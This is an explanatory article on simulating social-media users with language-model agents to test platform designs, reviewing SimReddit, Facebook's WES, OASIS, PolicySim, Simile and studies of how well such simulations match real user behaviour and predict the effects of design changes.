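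They also warned that a designer who has fixed every problem in the simulation may assume that no others remain. They compared this with the "implied truth effect", in which warning labels on some false stories make people more inclined to believe the ones without labels. But they argued that a small group of testers would miss even more, because the model was trained on so many kinds of behaviour. That is plausible for insults and spam, which are common on the web, but less so for harms that come from a new feature, like the public contacts in Google Buzz, because the training data would include little or nothing about them.

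Their other main concern was that designers might replace real people with simulated ones. Online harassment has driven many women and members of minorities out of public discussions, so a model trained on those discussions may leave out what they would have said. A designer could then overlook their needs without noticing that anyone was missing. Park and colleagues therefore wanted designers to use simulations alongside direct work with future members.

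Finally, people who want to harm communities could use the tool to flood real forums with believable fake members. Park and colleagues recommended giving access only to vetted designers, storing everything the tool generates in one place, and searching the web for signs that the tool's users were posting it elsewhere. Digg's problems with bots in 2026 suggest that the danger was real, although those bots worked without SimReddit.

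### Bots on Facebook's own code

Two years earlier, Facebook had taken the opposite approach and simulated users on a platform that already existed. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes a system called Web-Enabled Simulation, which runs bots on the company's real software, hundreds of millions of lines of code, while keeping them away from real users. According to Meta's *A Facebook-scale simulator to detect harmful behaviors* (2020), the company wanted the system because people's behaviour varies over time and between places, so it is hard to anticipate how they will respond to even a small change.

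Some of these bots follow fixed rules, and others learn by trial and error, repeating whatever earns a reward. They do not write posts with a language model. To study scams, for example, engineers reward one bot for finding suitable victims and program others to behave like likely victims. An adjustable layer between the bots and the software controls what each bot can see and do. The system tries many settings to find ones that frustrate the scammer with little noticeable effect on normal users. Engineers can therefore test a restriction before building it into Facebook. One option is to hide likely victims from scammers, which might work even if Facebook can't tell who the scammers are.

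The system can also look for privacy faults. A bot repeatedly tries to open another bot's private photos, and if it suddenly succeeds, a recent code change has probably broken something. Facebook's engineers were making more than 100,000 changes a week, so they could hardly check each one by hand. VentureBeat's *Facebook details the AI simulation tool it built* (2020) reported that each scenario may need only a few bots, but the system can run thousands of scenarios at once.

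Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish between realism about the platform and realism about its users. SimReddit's users are somewhat realistic, but its platform is hardly realistic at all. Facebook's system had a realistic platform and often did not need realistic users. For example, engineers could find certain faults in Messenger just by having bots message each other regularly and watching whether the number of messages dropped.

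That makes simulated users a good way to catch software that does something its makers did not intend, but much less useful when the makers intended the wrong thing. A bot could have confirmed that Google Buzz made people's contacts public, but not that users would object. The share of problems that the method could catch may also be modest. Up to 25% of Facebook's most serious bugs came from interactions between users, and a program could automatically recognise at least a tenth of those. If the shares were exactly 25% and a tenth, the method could catch about 2.5% of the most serious bugs.

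The 2020 paper was mainly a research plan. It gives no figures for scams prevented or privacy faults caught, and it leaves out details of the scam work because they would help scammers. Only Facebook could use the system, since nobody else had the code.

### Larger populations

Park and his colleagues later gave simulated people a memory. In 2023 they put 25 of them in a game town called Smallville, where the simulated people kept daily routines, made plans and formed relationships. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Park recalled that a café owner decided to hold a Valentine's Day party and invited her customers. Some came and others forgot. Unlike in SimReddit, events in one conversation could affect another.

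*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied similar ideas to social media on a much larger scale, with up to a million simulated users on an imitation of either X or Reddit. A database stores the users, their posts and who follows whom. A feed-ranking program chooses what each user sees, so an operator can experiment with the ranking, which Park and colleagues had left out. A language model chooses what the user does from 21 possible actions, including liking, reposting, muting and doing nothing. A clock makes users more active at some hours than others.

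For the Reddit version, Yang and colleagues used a ranking formula that Reddit had made public:

score = log₁₀(max(|*u* − *d*|, 1)) + sign(*u* − *d*) × (*t* − *t*₀) / 45,000

Here *u* and *d* are the numbers of votes up and down, *t* is the time of posting in seconds and *t*₀ is a fixed starting date. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 net votes to 100 raises the score by 1, as does posting 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) later. A well-liked post therefore needs ten times as many net votes to rank level with one 12.5 hours newer. An operator who wanted good posts to stay visible for longer could increase the 45,000 and run the simulation again.

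The largest experiment had a million users, but about 55% of them would never have done anything, because each ordinary user had only a 1% chance of becoming active in each of the 60 steps. A step represents three minutes, so the whole run covered three hours of platform time, and it took up to a week on 24 high-end processors. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that not every action in OASIS involves the language model, which also saves computing. A harm that takes months to develop would require far too much computing to simulate this way.

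Yang and colleagues simulated the spread of 198 real stories on Twitter, each involving 100 to 700 users, and the simulated curves were off by about 30%. Roughly the right number of users took part, but the chains of reposts were too short.

The simulated users also followed the crowd more than people do. When the researchers gave a Reddit comment an initial dislike, simulated users tended to add more dislikes or hold back their likes, while real users tended to push the score back up. An operator who used these agents to test a downvote button would probably overestimate the number of pile-ons.

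OASIS also depends on data from a live service. For the Twitter stories, it started with real users' profiles, past posts, followers and hours of activity, and it became less accurate when Yang and colleagues removed the activity hours. A founder with an empty platform has no such data, so the approach does not solve the cold start problem.

### Letting the simulation choose the policy

*PolicySim*, from 2026, depends on data in the same way. It is more ambitious because it uses a simulation to search for a better policy, whereas SimReddit left that to the designer. Two of *PolicySim*'s authors work at MYbank, part of the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, which also helped to fund the paper.

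The researchers argue that prompting is not enough to make a model behave like a user of a particular platform, so they train a small model on records of real users from Twitter or Weibo, a Chinese social network. Each user gets a profile covering their likely occupation, interests, writing style and interaction habits. The researchers first train the model to reproduce how each user actually responded to an event. They then train it to prefer that real response over different ones it generated.

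Up to 1,000 of these simulated users then interact, and the program adjusts either which posts the feed recommends to whom or the probability that a given user's posts reach other people. After each round it receives a reward. If the aim is to get opponents talking, the reward is larger when the two users disagree more and when the reader engages more actively with the post, and smaller when the response is toxic. If the aim is to reduce misinformation, the reward depends on whether fewer users are misinformed than before.

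The program learns using a contextual bandit, a method named after the problem of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. It favours choices that have worked well so far but keeps trying others in case they are better. It also takes into account a user's profile, recent memories and connections, so it can learn, for example, that a certain kind of post works for one user and starts a fight with another. In the experiments it beat two simpler methods, although the judges were again simulated users.

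A simulation's errors matter more the more heavily the choice of policy depends on it. A designer can ignore an implausible conversation in SimReddit, and 15 of the 16 participants noticed things that seemed unlikely. A program that searches for the highest reward can't judge plausibility. If simulated users are unusually polite to opponents, for example, the program will tend to find policies that exploit this, and those policies could work badly on real people. Facebook's system leaves more room for human judgement because it suggests changes for engineers to consider and does not edit the platform's code itself.

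### Simulation as a business

Three of the six people who wrote the 2022 paper later founded Simile, a company that sells simulations. Park is its chief executive, and his co-founders, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, were his advisers at Stanford. Simile raised $100 million in February 2026. Five months later it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*. They had not founded Simile when they evaluated SimReddit, but they had a large financial interest in the company when they made their recent statements about accuracy.

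Their claims have also grown. In 2022 they ruled out ever forecasting how a community would develop. Simile's launch statement, *The Simulation Company*, announces a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation, at any scale". The two claims don't quite conflict, because the company mostly does something easier. It works with polling firms such as Gallup to interview real people, builds a simulated version of each, and lets clients question the simulations. This is closer to a survey than to a forum where people provoke each other. Park also says that the models have improved a great deal since GPT-3, though he thinks ordinary language models have stopped getting better at imitating people.

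The company's best-known accuracy figure, about 85%, comes from a study of 1,052 Americans. According to Turing Post, a newsletter about AI, the score is relative to how consistently people repeated their own survey answers two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, a simulated person with a score of 85% would match them on about 68% of the questions. The figure does not measure how well simulated people predict what a group will do after an operator changes a rule.

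Huxiu's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, puts the value of Simile's competitor Aaru at nearly $1 billion and reports that the company got the 2024 American election wrong. *From Tokens To Agents* mentions two smaller competitors, Artificial Societies and Chirper.ai, that have built simulated social platforms.

Simile's sales pitch is close to the original idea of finding problems before a launch. But none of the six customers quoted on Simile's website runs a social network. They include a pharmacy chain, a bank and a drinks manufacturer, and they mostly want to know what consumers think of their products.

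## Do simulated users behave enough like real ones?

SimReddit's inventors tested it by asking people to tell its conversations from real ones. Critics say that researchers still rely too much on tests of this kind, and that language models have made the old problem of validating simulations harder. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) make this case most fully in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, which reviews 35 studies of interacting language-model agents that stand in for people, including SimReddit, Smallville and OASIS.

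### How researchers check their simulations

Larooij and Törnberg call a check objective if it uses statistics to compare the simulation with real data, and subjective if somebody judges whether the behaviour looks right. In 15 of the 35 studies, researchers used only subjective checks. In another seven, they used objective checks only as supporting evidence. Some researchers asked a language model to judge how believable a language model's output was. Most ran their simulation only once, which Larooij and Törnberg compare to drawing conclusions from a single case.

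A simulation has *operational validity* if it is accurate enough for its intended use. Someone testing a new feed ranking, for example, needs simulated users to reply to the posts that real users would reply to, and at similar times. Researchers who simulate social media have tended to check whether the posts have a realistic style, which matters little for this test unless the ranking depends on style.

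Agent-based models were hard to validate long before researchers added language models to them. Modellers often made up the agents' rules by intuition, and a model with enough adjustable settings can match almost any data. Other researchers could almost never reproduce the results, and some findings turned out to come from software bugs.

Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models add new difficulties. Nobody can fully explain why a language model passed on a post, whereas a rule such as "pass on a post if two neighbours have done so" is easy to read. The same input can produce different behaviour next time. The agents may act out stereotypes of the people they represent, repeat events from the training text, or recall things that never happened in the simulation. Running a language model for every agent is expensive, which discourages researchers from repeating a simulation or varying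 its settings.

A simulation's settings can strongly affect its results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. They gave GPT-5.2 the same persona, a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. With 30 runs of each version, the layout alone changed the rate of cooperation by as much as 76 percentage points. The same change moved another model's rate by one point. If a founder rewrites her rules as a list and simulated members behave better, the list format may therefore be the cause.

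The review shows that researchers had not checked their simulations properly, but it does not show that the simulations were wrong. Its search for studies ended in March 2025, and researchers have run stricter tests since. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) still describes a "validation crisis" in the field.

### Posts, conversations and populations

Simulated users can resemble real ones in three ways, and researchers have to check each separately. Their posts can read like something a person wrote, their conversations can be as coherent as real ones, and the simulated population can include realistic numbers of people who argue, say nothing or leave.

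Simulated users can resemble real ones in some ways but not others. A program that copied replies word for word from a real forum and shuffled them would produce genuine posts but threads that made no sense. If it instead copied whole threads but picked only the polite ones, the conversations would be genuine, but an operator who used them to plan moderation would expect almost no work. *PolicySim* checked these things separately by comparing generated posts with real ones, predicting what users would do, and tracking how the spread of opinions changed.

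Software is better than people at detecting generated posts. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine openly available models write one-sentence replies in the style of particular users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. They then trained a classifier to tell the generated replies from real ones. Guessing would be right half the time, and the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. They tried several ways to make the replies more convincing, such as showing the model examples of the user's writing, or generating 20 replies and keeping the most human-looking one. The classifier was still right 70–80% of the time. The replies that best evaded it were also further in meaning from what the user had written.

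Most of these models were small, but the one large model did no better. A classifier can also use clues that may not matter to a community, such as the number of hashtags.

*Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (Münker, Schwager and Rettinger, 2025) tests whether a model can reproduce what a particular user did. It uses posts by American and German politicians on X from early 2023 and ordinary users' replies to them. The researchers either gave a small model examples of a user's past replies or fine-tuned it, which means training it further on such data. They scored the overlap in wording between generated and real replies on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.019 to 0.239 for English replies, but only from 0.005 to 0.021 for German ones.

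They also trained a separate program to predict whether a user would reply to a post. It was right 98% of the time in English and 70% in German, on test sets where half the posts had received a reply from the user. They concluded that researchers should measure realism before running a simulation and use a model only in the setting where they fitted it.

The difference may have more to do with the amount of data than with language, since they collected nearly 100 times as many English replies as German ones. They also removed posts shorter than 32 characters and kept only the most active users, so the models never learned from people who write only very short posts or who read a lot but seldom reply. A founder can't follow their main advice before launch, because a new platform has no user data yet.

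*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit threads from December 2023, after the training data for GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B ended. One of the two models replaced every comment in a thread with a new one of about the same length, keeping the thread's structure, including who replied to whom. Participants saw the real and generated versions side by side and chose the one they thought people had written. The analysis covered 1,205 choices by 203 people.

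| Model that wrote the comments | Participants who chose correctly |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 66% |
| Both together | 61% |

Participants were wrong 39% of the time, close to the 41% for SimReddit, which used a much older model. Bouleimen and colleagues note that this exceeds the 30% often associated with passing Alan Turing's test of machine conversation. But 30% is a low bar here, because someone guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, and Turing imagined a judge who could ask questions. Longer conversations were not reliably easier to spot. The 58 most successful participants mostly relied on style, such as an overly formal tone, and about a fifth of them noticed that the generated users agreed with each other too much.

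The researchers copied the structure of the real threads, so the test could not show whether a simulation would get that structure right. A simulation of a whole forum also has to decide who speaks, how often, and when a thread ends.

*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* gave the agents more of these decisions. It simulated the technology forum of Voat, a site similar to Reddit, and compared 30 simulated months with 30 real ones. The forum was small, with about 576 users a month and roughly one comment per post.

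The simulation came close to the real numbers of users and opening posts, but the researchers had used other months from the same forum to set the population, its growth and how often people posted, which makes the match less impressive. Simulated threads were too long, and the average post or comment was too toxic. Simulated opening posts were much more toxic than real ones, while simulated comments were less toxic than real comments. An operator who relied on this simulation would assign too many moderators to opening posts and too few to comments.

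Moltbook, a copy of Reddit for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows what agents do when no researcher directs them. People register agents, which then post, comment and vote on a schedule. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared two weeks of activity in five Moltbook communities with activity in Reddit communities on the same topics.

| | Moltbook | Reddit |
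|---|---|---|
| Average posts and comments per author | 14.8 | 2.3 |
| Most posts and comments by one author | 4,219 | 216 |
| Share written by the top 1% of authors | 47.7% | 13.5% |
| Authors active in more than one of the five communities | 33.8% | 0.5% |
| Negative emotional words in posts | 1.0% | 2.9% |

The language differed most in communities where people confess or complain about personal troubles. Goyal and colleagues conclude that copying a platform's design does not reproduce its users' behaviour.

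Other researchers have found more resemblance. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed about 185,000 Moltbook agents and found many of the statistical patterns known from human communities. But *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) explains why some of these patterns are weak evidence that the agents behave like people. A few accounts doing most of the posting, and short chains of contacts linking almost everyone, are common in many kinds of networks. A simulation can reproduce both patterns and still be wrong about how much people post or how often they fight.

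Moltbook is an imperfect test because its agents were not trying to behave like typical Reddit users. Their owners gave them varied instructions, and researchers could not tell which agents were acting on their own. A designer can also limit how often a simulated user posts, though before launch she can only guess what limit is realistic.

### Survey respondents and digital copies

Surveys allow a cleaner test, because researchers can compare simulated answers directly with real ones. They are also easier to simulate than forums, because respondents don't interact with each other.

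*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports good results for groups. It measures error as the share of simulated answers to each question that would have to change to match the real percentages. On questions held back from training, the error was 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for an ordinary statistical model based on demographics and 5.6% for assuming that every group matched the national figure. The simulation also got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, against 76.8% for the statistical model. These improvements are real but small, and the held-back questions came from the same families of surveys as the training data. On an additional set of new questions, the simulation was less accurate than Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models.

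The strongest evidence that simulated users can copy individuals comes from the study behind Simile's accuracy claim, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI system interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the participants also took surveys. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used this material to predict their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

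| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same people answering again two weeks later | 79.5% |

People don't always repeat their own answers, so 72.8% is close to the best anyone could expect. But the simulations given only demographic facts, as in most studies, were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer every time.

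Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much worse results. They used digital twins, which are simulated copies of real people, each based on that person's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 new studies, they asked the people and their twins the same questions and measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, a model given only demographic facts scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

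Peng and colleagues also checked whether the twins could tell people apart, for example by predicting who would be more willing to share the article. The average correlation was about 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even the twins' average answers were off by about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ. Peng and colleagues compare this to the error from asking about ten people.

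The choice of model probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro without much improvement. The subject matter may explain more of it. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, which people had discussed in their interviews. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, asked about many unfamiliar situations. Park and two of his co-authors are founders of Simile, though they also report their failures.

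Participants in the study played five economic games for real money, and richer information did not help Claude predict their choices. With interviews and surveys, its average error was 0.29 on a scale of 0 to 1, slightly worse than the 0.28 from guessing the average choice every time. This failure matters a good deal for platforms because insulting a stranger or passing on a rumour has consequences, so deciding whether to do it is probably more like playing these games than answering a survey.

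### Faults that matter for a platform

Simulated users are often too polite. Developers train chat models to be helpful and inoffensive. In tests by Pagan and colleagues, these models were easier to tell from people than versions without this training, and toxicity was one of the most reliable clues on all three platforms. A designer repeating the SimReddit exercise with a modern chatbot might therefore see fewer convincing trolls.

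Making the model ruder does not necessarily fix this. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) gave models a user's past posts to imitate, and most produced replies more toxic than that user's typical post. The Voat researchers deliberately chose a model without the usual restrictions, and it put the toxicity in the wrong place.

Simulated people also differ too little from each other. Peng and colleagues found less variation among the twins than among real people in 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Park and colleagues' study, survey answers from simulations using demographic facts had 70% of the spread of real people's answers. Using interviews and surveys raised this to 87%.

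A modest loss of variety can remove most of the extreme users. Suppose, for illustration, that hostility follows a bell curve and that only people at least three standard deviations above average harass strangers. A million real people would then include about 1,350 harassers. A simulated population with the same average but 70% of the spread would have about 9 in a million, and one with 87% would have about 280. Nobody has measured hostility in this way, but a simulation with too little variety could leave out the users who matter most to a founder worried about harassment.

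Simulations may portray minorities as stereotypes, or less accurately than other people. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In Park and colleagues' study, simulations based on a paragraph each participant had written agreed more with a demographic stereotype than with the participant. Simulations based on both interviews and surveys agreed more with the participant, and the gaps in accuracy by education and income shrank to about the size of the gaps in people's own consistency. That is encouraging, but SimReddit relies on short personas.

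Simulated users have nothing to lose, and many have no memory. A real member who is banned may lose friends or an audience and may come back under another name, as Mr. Bungle did at LambdaMOO, whereas a simulated troll comes back only if the program runs it again. The Voat agents did not remember earlier conversations, which is probably why the same pairs of users met again less often than on the real forum. Adding memory may not be enough. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023), an early experiment with agents that had memory, warns that memory worked less well in long simulations and that agents may become more alike, though newer models may do better.

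### The novelty objection

Even if developers corrected all these faults, sceptics would have another reason for doubt:

1. A language model produces text that follows patterns in its training data.
2. That data describes how people behaved on existing platforms.
3. A new feature has no history of use, so the data does not describe how people will misuse it.
4. A simulation is therefore least likely to produce the failures that depend on what is new.
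5. Those failures do the most damage, because nobody has prepared for them.

If all this is right, the surprises a designer most needs to see are the ones least likely to appear.

Running the simulation more often helps only with failures that the model sometimes produces. The formula for rare events works for runs of a simulation as well as for posts:

| How often the failure appears in a run | Chance of seeing it in 100 runs | Chance in 1,000 runs |
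|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | 63% | Over 99% |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 run in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Never | 0% | 0% |

These figures assume that the designer notices the failure when it appears. If she overlooks it half the time, the 63% falls to 39%. They also depend on how often the failure appears in the simulation, which may have little to do with how often it would happen in reality. Google Buzz exposed users' contacts by default, but a simulation that left out contacts would have missed this however many times Google ran it.

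Some evidence supports the early steps of the argument. *From Tokens To Agents* warns that language models struggle with situations very different from their training examples, including the effects of new policies. Peng and colleagues tested whether twins, like people, tend to stick with whatever option is already selected. The twins did so strongly in a classic experiment, which the model had probably read about, but not in a newly designed one. How users respond to an unfamiliar default matters to designers, as the makers of Buzz and Horizon Worlds found out.

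The later steps are weaker because new features are usually made of familiar parts. Buzz combined an email address book with a public list of contacts, and the training data contains plenty about stalkers, jealous spouses and leaked addresses. A model prompted with a description of the default and the persona of a woman hiding from her former husband might well write her complaint. But someone would have to include both in the prompt, and a designer who thought of that persona would already have found part of the problem.

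It also isn't clear that new kinds of failure do the most damage. Digg closed because of bots, and impersonators ruined Twitter's paid verification, and both were old problems. The objection is strong against treating a simulation that shows no problems as proof that a new feature is safe, but much weaker against using simulations to prepare for trolls and spam.

Researchers could test this directly by choosing features that launched after a model's training data ended, some of which failed and some of which did not. They could then give the model only what the designers knew before launch and count how often each failure appeared. Among the studies described here, Peng and colleagues' new experiments come closest, but they tested individuals answering questions, not users of a new feature.

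### The defenders' reply

Defenders of simulation can accept most of this and still find simulation useful. SimReddit was never meant to forecast anything. A simulated conversation only needs to suggest a problem, which the designer can then judge for herself. The designer who banned "noobs" from the Counter-Strike forum did not need to know whether real trolls would use the word in 1% of threads or 10%. An implausible conversation wastes only the minute it takes to read.

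Ye and colleagues draw a similar line. They ask for only modest evidence when someone uses a simulation to explore ideas, although the result should still not depend on a single prompt, run or model. They want stronger evidence when someone uses it to explain why something happens, and the strongest when someone uses it to choose a policy. Applied to a platform's designers, the reply covers some uses much better than others:

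| Use | What has to be realistic | Does the reply cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding abuses to write rules against | Some of the posts | Yes |
| Practising how to answer a troll | Single conversations | Mostly |
| Deciding how many moderators to recruit | The mix of users and how much they post | No |
| Choosing between two feed rankings | How users respond to the change | No |
| Deciding that a new feature is safe | Every serious kind of failure | No |

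Simulated users are mostly adequate for practising how to handle a troll, but they tend to agree too readily, so a moderator may overestimate how well a gentle reprimand works.

Using simulated members to find possible abuses also carries some risk. If a designer writes a rule for every unpleasant thing a simulated member does, she may forbid things that real members would enjoy, as Sam perhaps did with her ban on announcing finished papers. She can limit this by asking a few likely members about a rule before adopting it. She has no such remedy if she drops a worry because it never came up in the simulation. The agents are polite, forgetful and similar to one another, so they could have left it out for reasons unrelated to her design.

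## Can simulation predict what a design change will do?

An operator choosing between two feed rankings needs to know how users would respond to each. A simulation helps only if it has *predictive validity*, meaning that its forecasts match what real users then do. It can produce convincing posts and accurate survey answers without predictive validity, because neither involves changing a design and observing how users respond.

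### Direction, order and size

An operator who simulates several versions of a feed and then tests them on real people can check whether the simulation correctly predicted the direction of each change's effect, the ranking of the versions, and the approximate size of the effects.

The direction of a change's effect is the easiest thing to predict, because a random guess is right half the time. Over ten changes, about one in 20 people guessing at random would get at least eight directions right. Putting options in the right order is harder when there are many, but with only three, a random guess has a one in six chance of being entirely correct.

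The size of a design change's effect is the hardest thing for a simulation to predict. An operator choosing the best of several options with equal drawbacks doesn't need to know the size, as long as the simulation exaggerates all the effects to a similar degree. It matters when the operator has to weigh a benefit against a drawback. For example, a ranking that cuts insults by 20% may be worth a 5% fall in the time people spend on the platform, but one that cuts them by 2% probably isn't.

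A forecast should also be more accurate than a simple rule. Several large experiments with feeds found no detectable effect on people's political attitudes, so someone who always predicted "no change" would have a good record on that measure without simulating anything.

### Two simulations compared with real experiments

*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) recreates a Facebook experiment, published in 2012, on 61 million users. Some users saw a message encouraging them to vote, some also saw which of their friends had voted, and a control group saw neither. The simulation had 20,000 users, with characteristics from American census data and follow links from Twitter. For about 30 simulated days they read posts and rated how likely they were to vote, and on election day they decided whether to vote.

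| Effect on turnout | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Plain message | None detectable | 1.2 points |
| Message naming friends, direct effect | 0.39 points | 3.9 points |
| Extra votes through friends for each direct vote | 4.7 | 0.4 |

The simulation got the direction and the order right, but its direct effect was ten times too large. On Facebook, most of the extra votes came from friends of the people who saw the message, while in the simulation most came from the people who saw it. An operator relying on the simulation would have wrongly concluded that the feature's effect mostly wouldn't spread from user to user.

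Shirani and Bayati point out that their simulated users saw the message for weeks instead of one day, had no other distractions and never met face to face. They add that other campaigns have raised turnout by 1% to 10%, a range that includes their result. The simulated message also began "VOTE OR BE SILENCED!", and users had to rate their chance of voting immediately after reading it, both of which may have contributed to the result.

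Li and colleagues' simulation of ways to get people to see more news came closer on the size of the effect, but only for one kind of change. Each simulated user saw 40 posts at each of 20 steps, and the researchers measured the share of users' likes, comments, reposts and follows that went to news.

| Version of the feed | Share of actions on news | Compared with real users? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.1% | |
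| Two news posts added | 7.6% | Yes |
| Four news posts added | 12.0% | Yes |
| Two added under a celebrity's name | 15.0% | No |
| Two added near the top | 40.8% | No |

The benchmark was a 2024 experiment in which Yu and colleagues nudged YouTube's recommendations towards news. The share of news rose by 12.0 percentage points in what people were shown and by 16.3 in what they watched, or 1.36 points of watching for each point of exposure. The simulated ratio was 1.33 with two added posts and 1.11 with four.

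This match is weaker than it looks, because even a user who picked posts at random would score 1. Adding ten points of news to a feed adds ten points of news to a random selection from it. Only the amount above 1 reflects how people choose, and it was 0.36 for real users and 0.33 and 0.11 for the two simulated versions, so one of the two came close. The studies also measured different behaviour, watching videos in one and reacting to posts in the other.

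Li and colleagues could not check the simulation's result for the winning option, because they know of no comparable experiment on people. They also give a reason to distrust that result. In the unchanged feed, 70% of simulated users' actions fell on the first three posts, and the top post got the same response whether or not it was news. People favour the top of a feed too, but they scroll through it, whereas a language model receives all 40 posts as one long text and may respond most to the beginning. If the simulation exaggerates the effect of position more than the effect of quantity, it could rank the options wrongly.

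### Six changes to a simulated network

Larooij and Törnberg, who had criticised how other researchers validate simulations, built their own to test six popular ideas for improving social media (*Can We Fix Social Media?*, 2025). It had 500 users, whose age, sex, income, education, religion and politics came from real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. A language model gave each user an occupation and hobbies. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and two other models gave similar results for the unmodified platform.

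Each run had 10,000 steps. At each step the program picked a random user, who could write a post about one of ten news headlines, repost something or follow someone. The user saw a timeline of ten posts, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from accounts they didn't. Larooij and Törnberg ran every version five times and looked at the network that formed.

They measured political separation with the *E-I index*, which compares external ties (follows between people of different parties) with internal ties (follows within a party):

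E-I = (external ties − internal ties) / (all ties)

The index is −1 if everybody follows only their own side and +1 if everybody follows only the other. The unmodified platform averaged −0.84, which means that (1 + 0.84) / 2, or 92%, of follows stayed within a party.

They measured inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for incomes. For *n* users with follower counts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and an average of *x̄*, it is

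*G* = (sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all pairs *i*, *j*) / (2*n*²*x̄*)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same number of followers and close to 1 if one person has them all. The unmodified platform scored 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. The average user had about seven followers and the most popular had about 200. A tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts.

Finally, they checked whether more partisan users had more influence. The correlation between users' strength of partisanship and their follower count was 0.11, and for reposts it was 0.09.

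| Change | Most followers of any user | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Strangers' posts in chronological order | 56 | Much less inequality, stronger link between partisanship and influence |
| Fewer heavily reposted posts | 132 | Somewhat less inequality, nothing else |
| More posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| More "bridging" posts | 168 | Slightly less separation, weaker link between partisanship and influence |
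| Hidden follower and repost counts | 190 | More following and reposting, same structure |
| Hidden biographies | 192 | Little change |

Chronological order had the largest effect, cutting the Gini coefficient from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. It did not reduce political separation, and it made partisan users more influential relative to others. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more against a neutral background.

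Bridging posts show qualities such as empathy and reasoning, which Google software scored. Favouring them moved the average E-I index from −0.84 to −0.74, and at that level 87% of follows still stayed within a party. It also made attention slightly more unequal, because a few high-scoring posts got most of the exposure. One of the five runs of the unmodified platform also scored −0.74. The improvement is probably real, but an operator who ran each version only once could easily have missed it.

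The link between partisanship and influence was weak to begin with. A correlation of 0.11 means partisanship accounts for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers. In a single run with 500 users, chance can produce correlations of up to about 0.09 in either direction. The correlation was 0.01 in one of the five runs. Larooij and Törnberg call the effect modest but count it among the three "dysfunctions" that their platform reproduces. A design change that strengthens or weakens such a small effect may not matter much to users.

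They describe their results as upper bounds, because they applied each change more strongly than a company would. The results are upper bounds only if real users would respond no more strongly than simulated ones. The four changes to the feed also affected only the five posts from strangers, and the effect might be larger if a company applied bridging scores to the whole timeline.

### Whether the problems arise without an algorithm

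Larooij and Törnberg conclude that separation, inequality and the influence of partisans can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization". If so, changing the ranking would not remove them, and platforms would need a more fundamental redesign. They propose that people repost what provokes them and reposts introduce their followers to new accounts, so emotional reactions determine who gains followers and what everyone sees next.

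But their unmodified platform did have a recommendation algorithm. Half of each timeline consisted of popular posts from strangers, chosen by how often they had been reposted. The paper describes this as a stand-in for algorithmic amplification and says the chronological version removes "algorithmic recommendations". Elsewhere it says, more carefully, only that the platform lacked complex recommendation algorithms.

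The chronological version is therefore the better test of the claim, and the results differ by problem. Inequality fell sharply without the popularity ranking, so the ranking caused much of it. Political separation did not fall, which supports the claim, and partisans gained influence.

The language model may still have contributed to the separation. Every simulated user had a political identity in its description, and most saw other users' biographies before deciding whether to follow them. In 2024 Chang and colleagues, whose work Shirani and Bayati built on, reported that language models produce networks with a realistic structure but overestimate how much people connect with their own political side. Hiding biographies did little to reduce the separation in Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, though users could probably still infer much about each other's politics from their posts.

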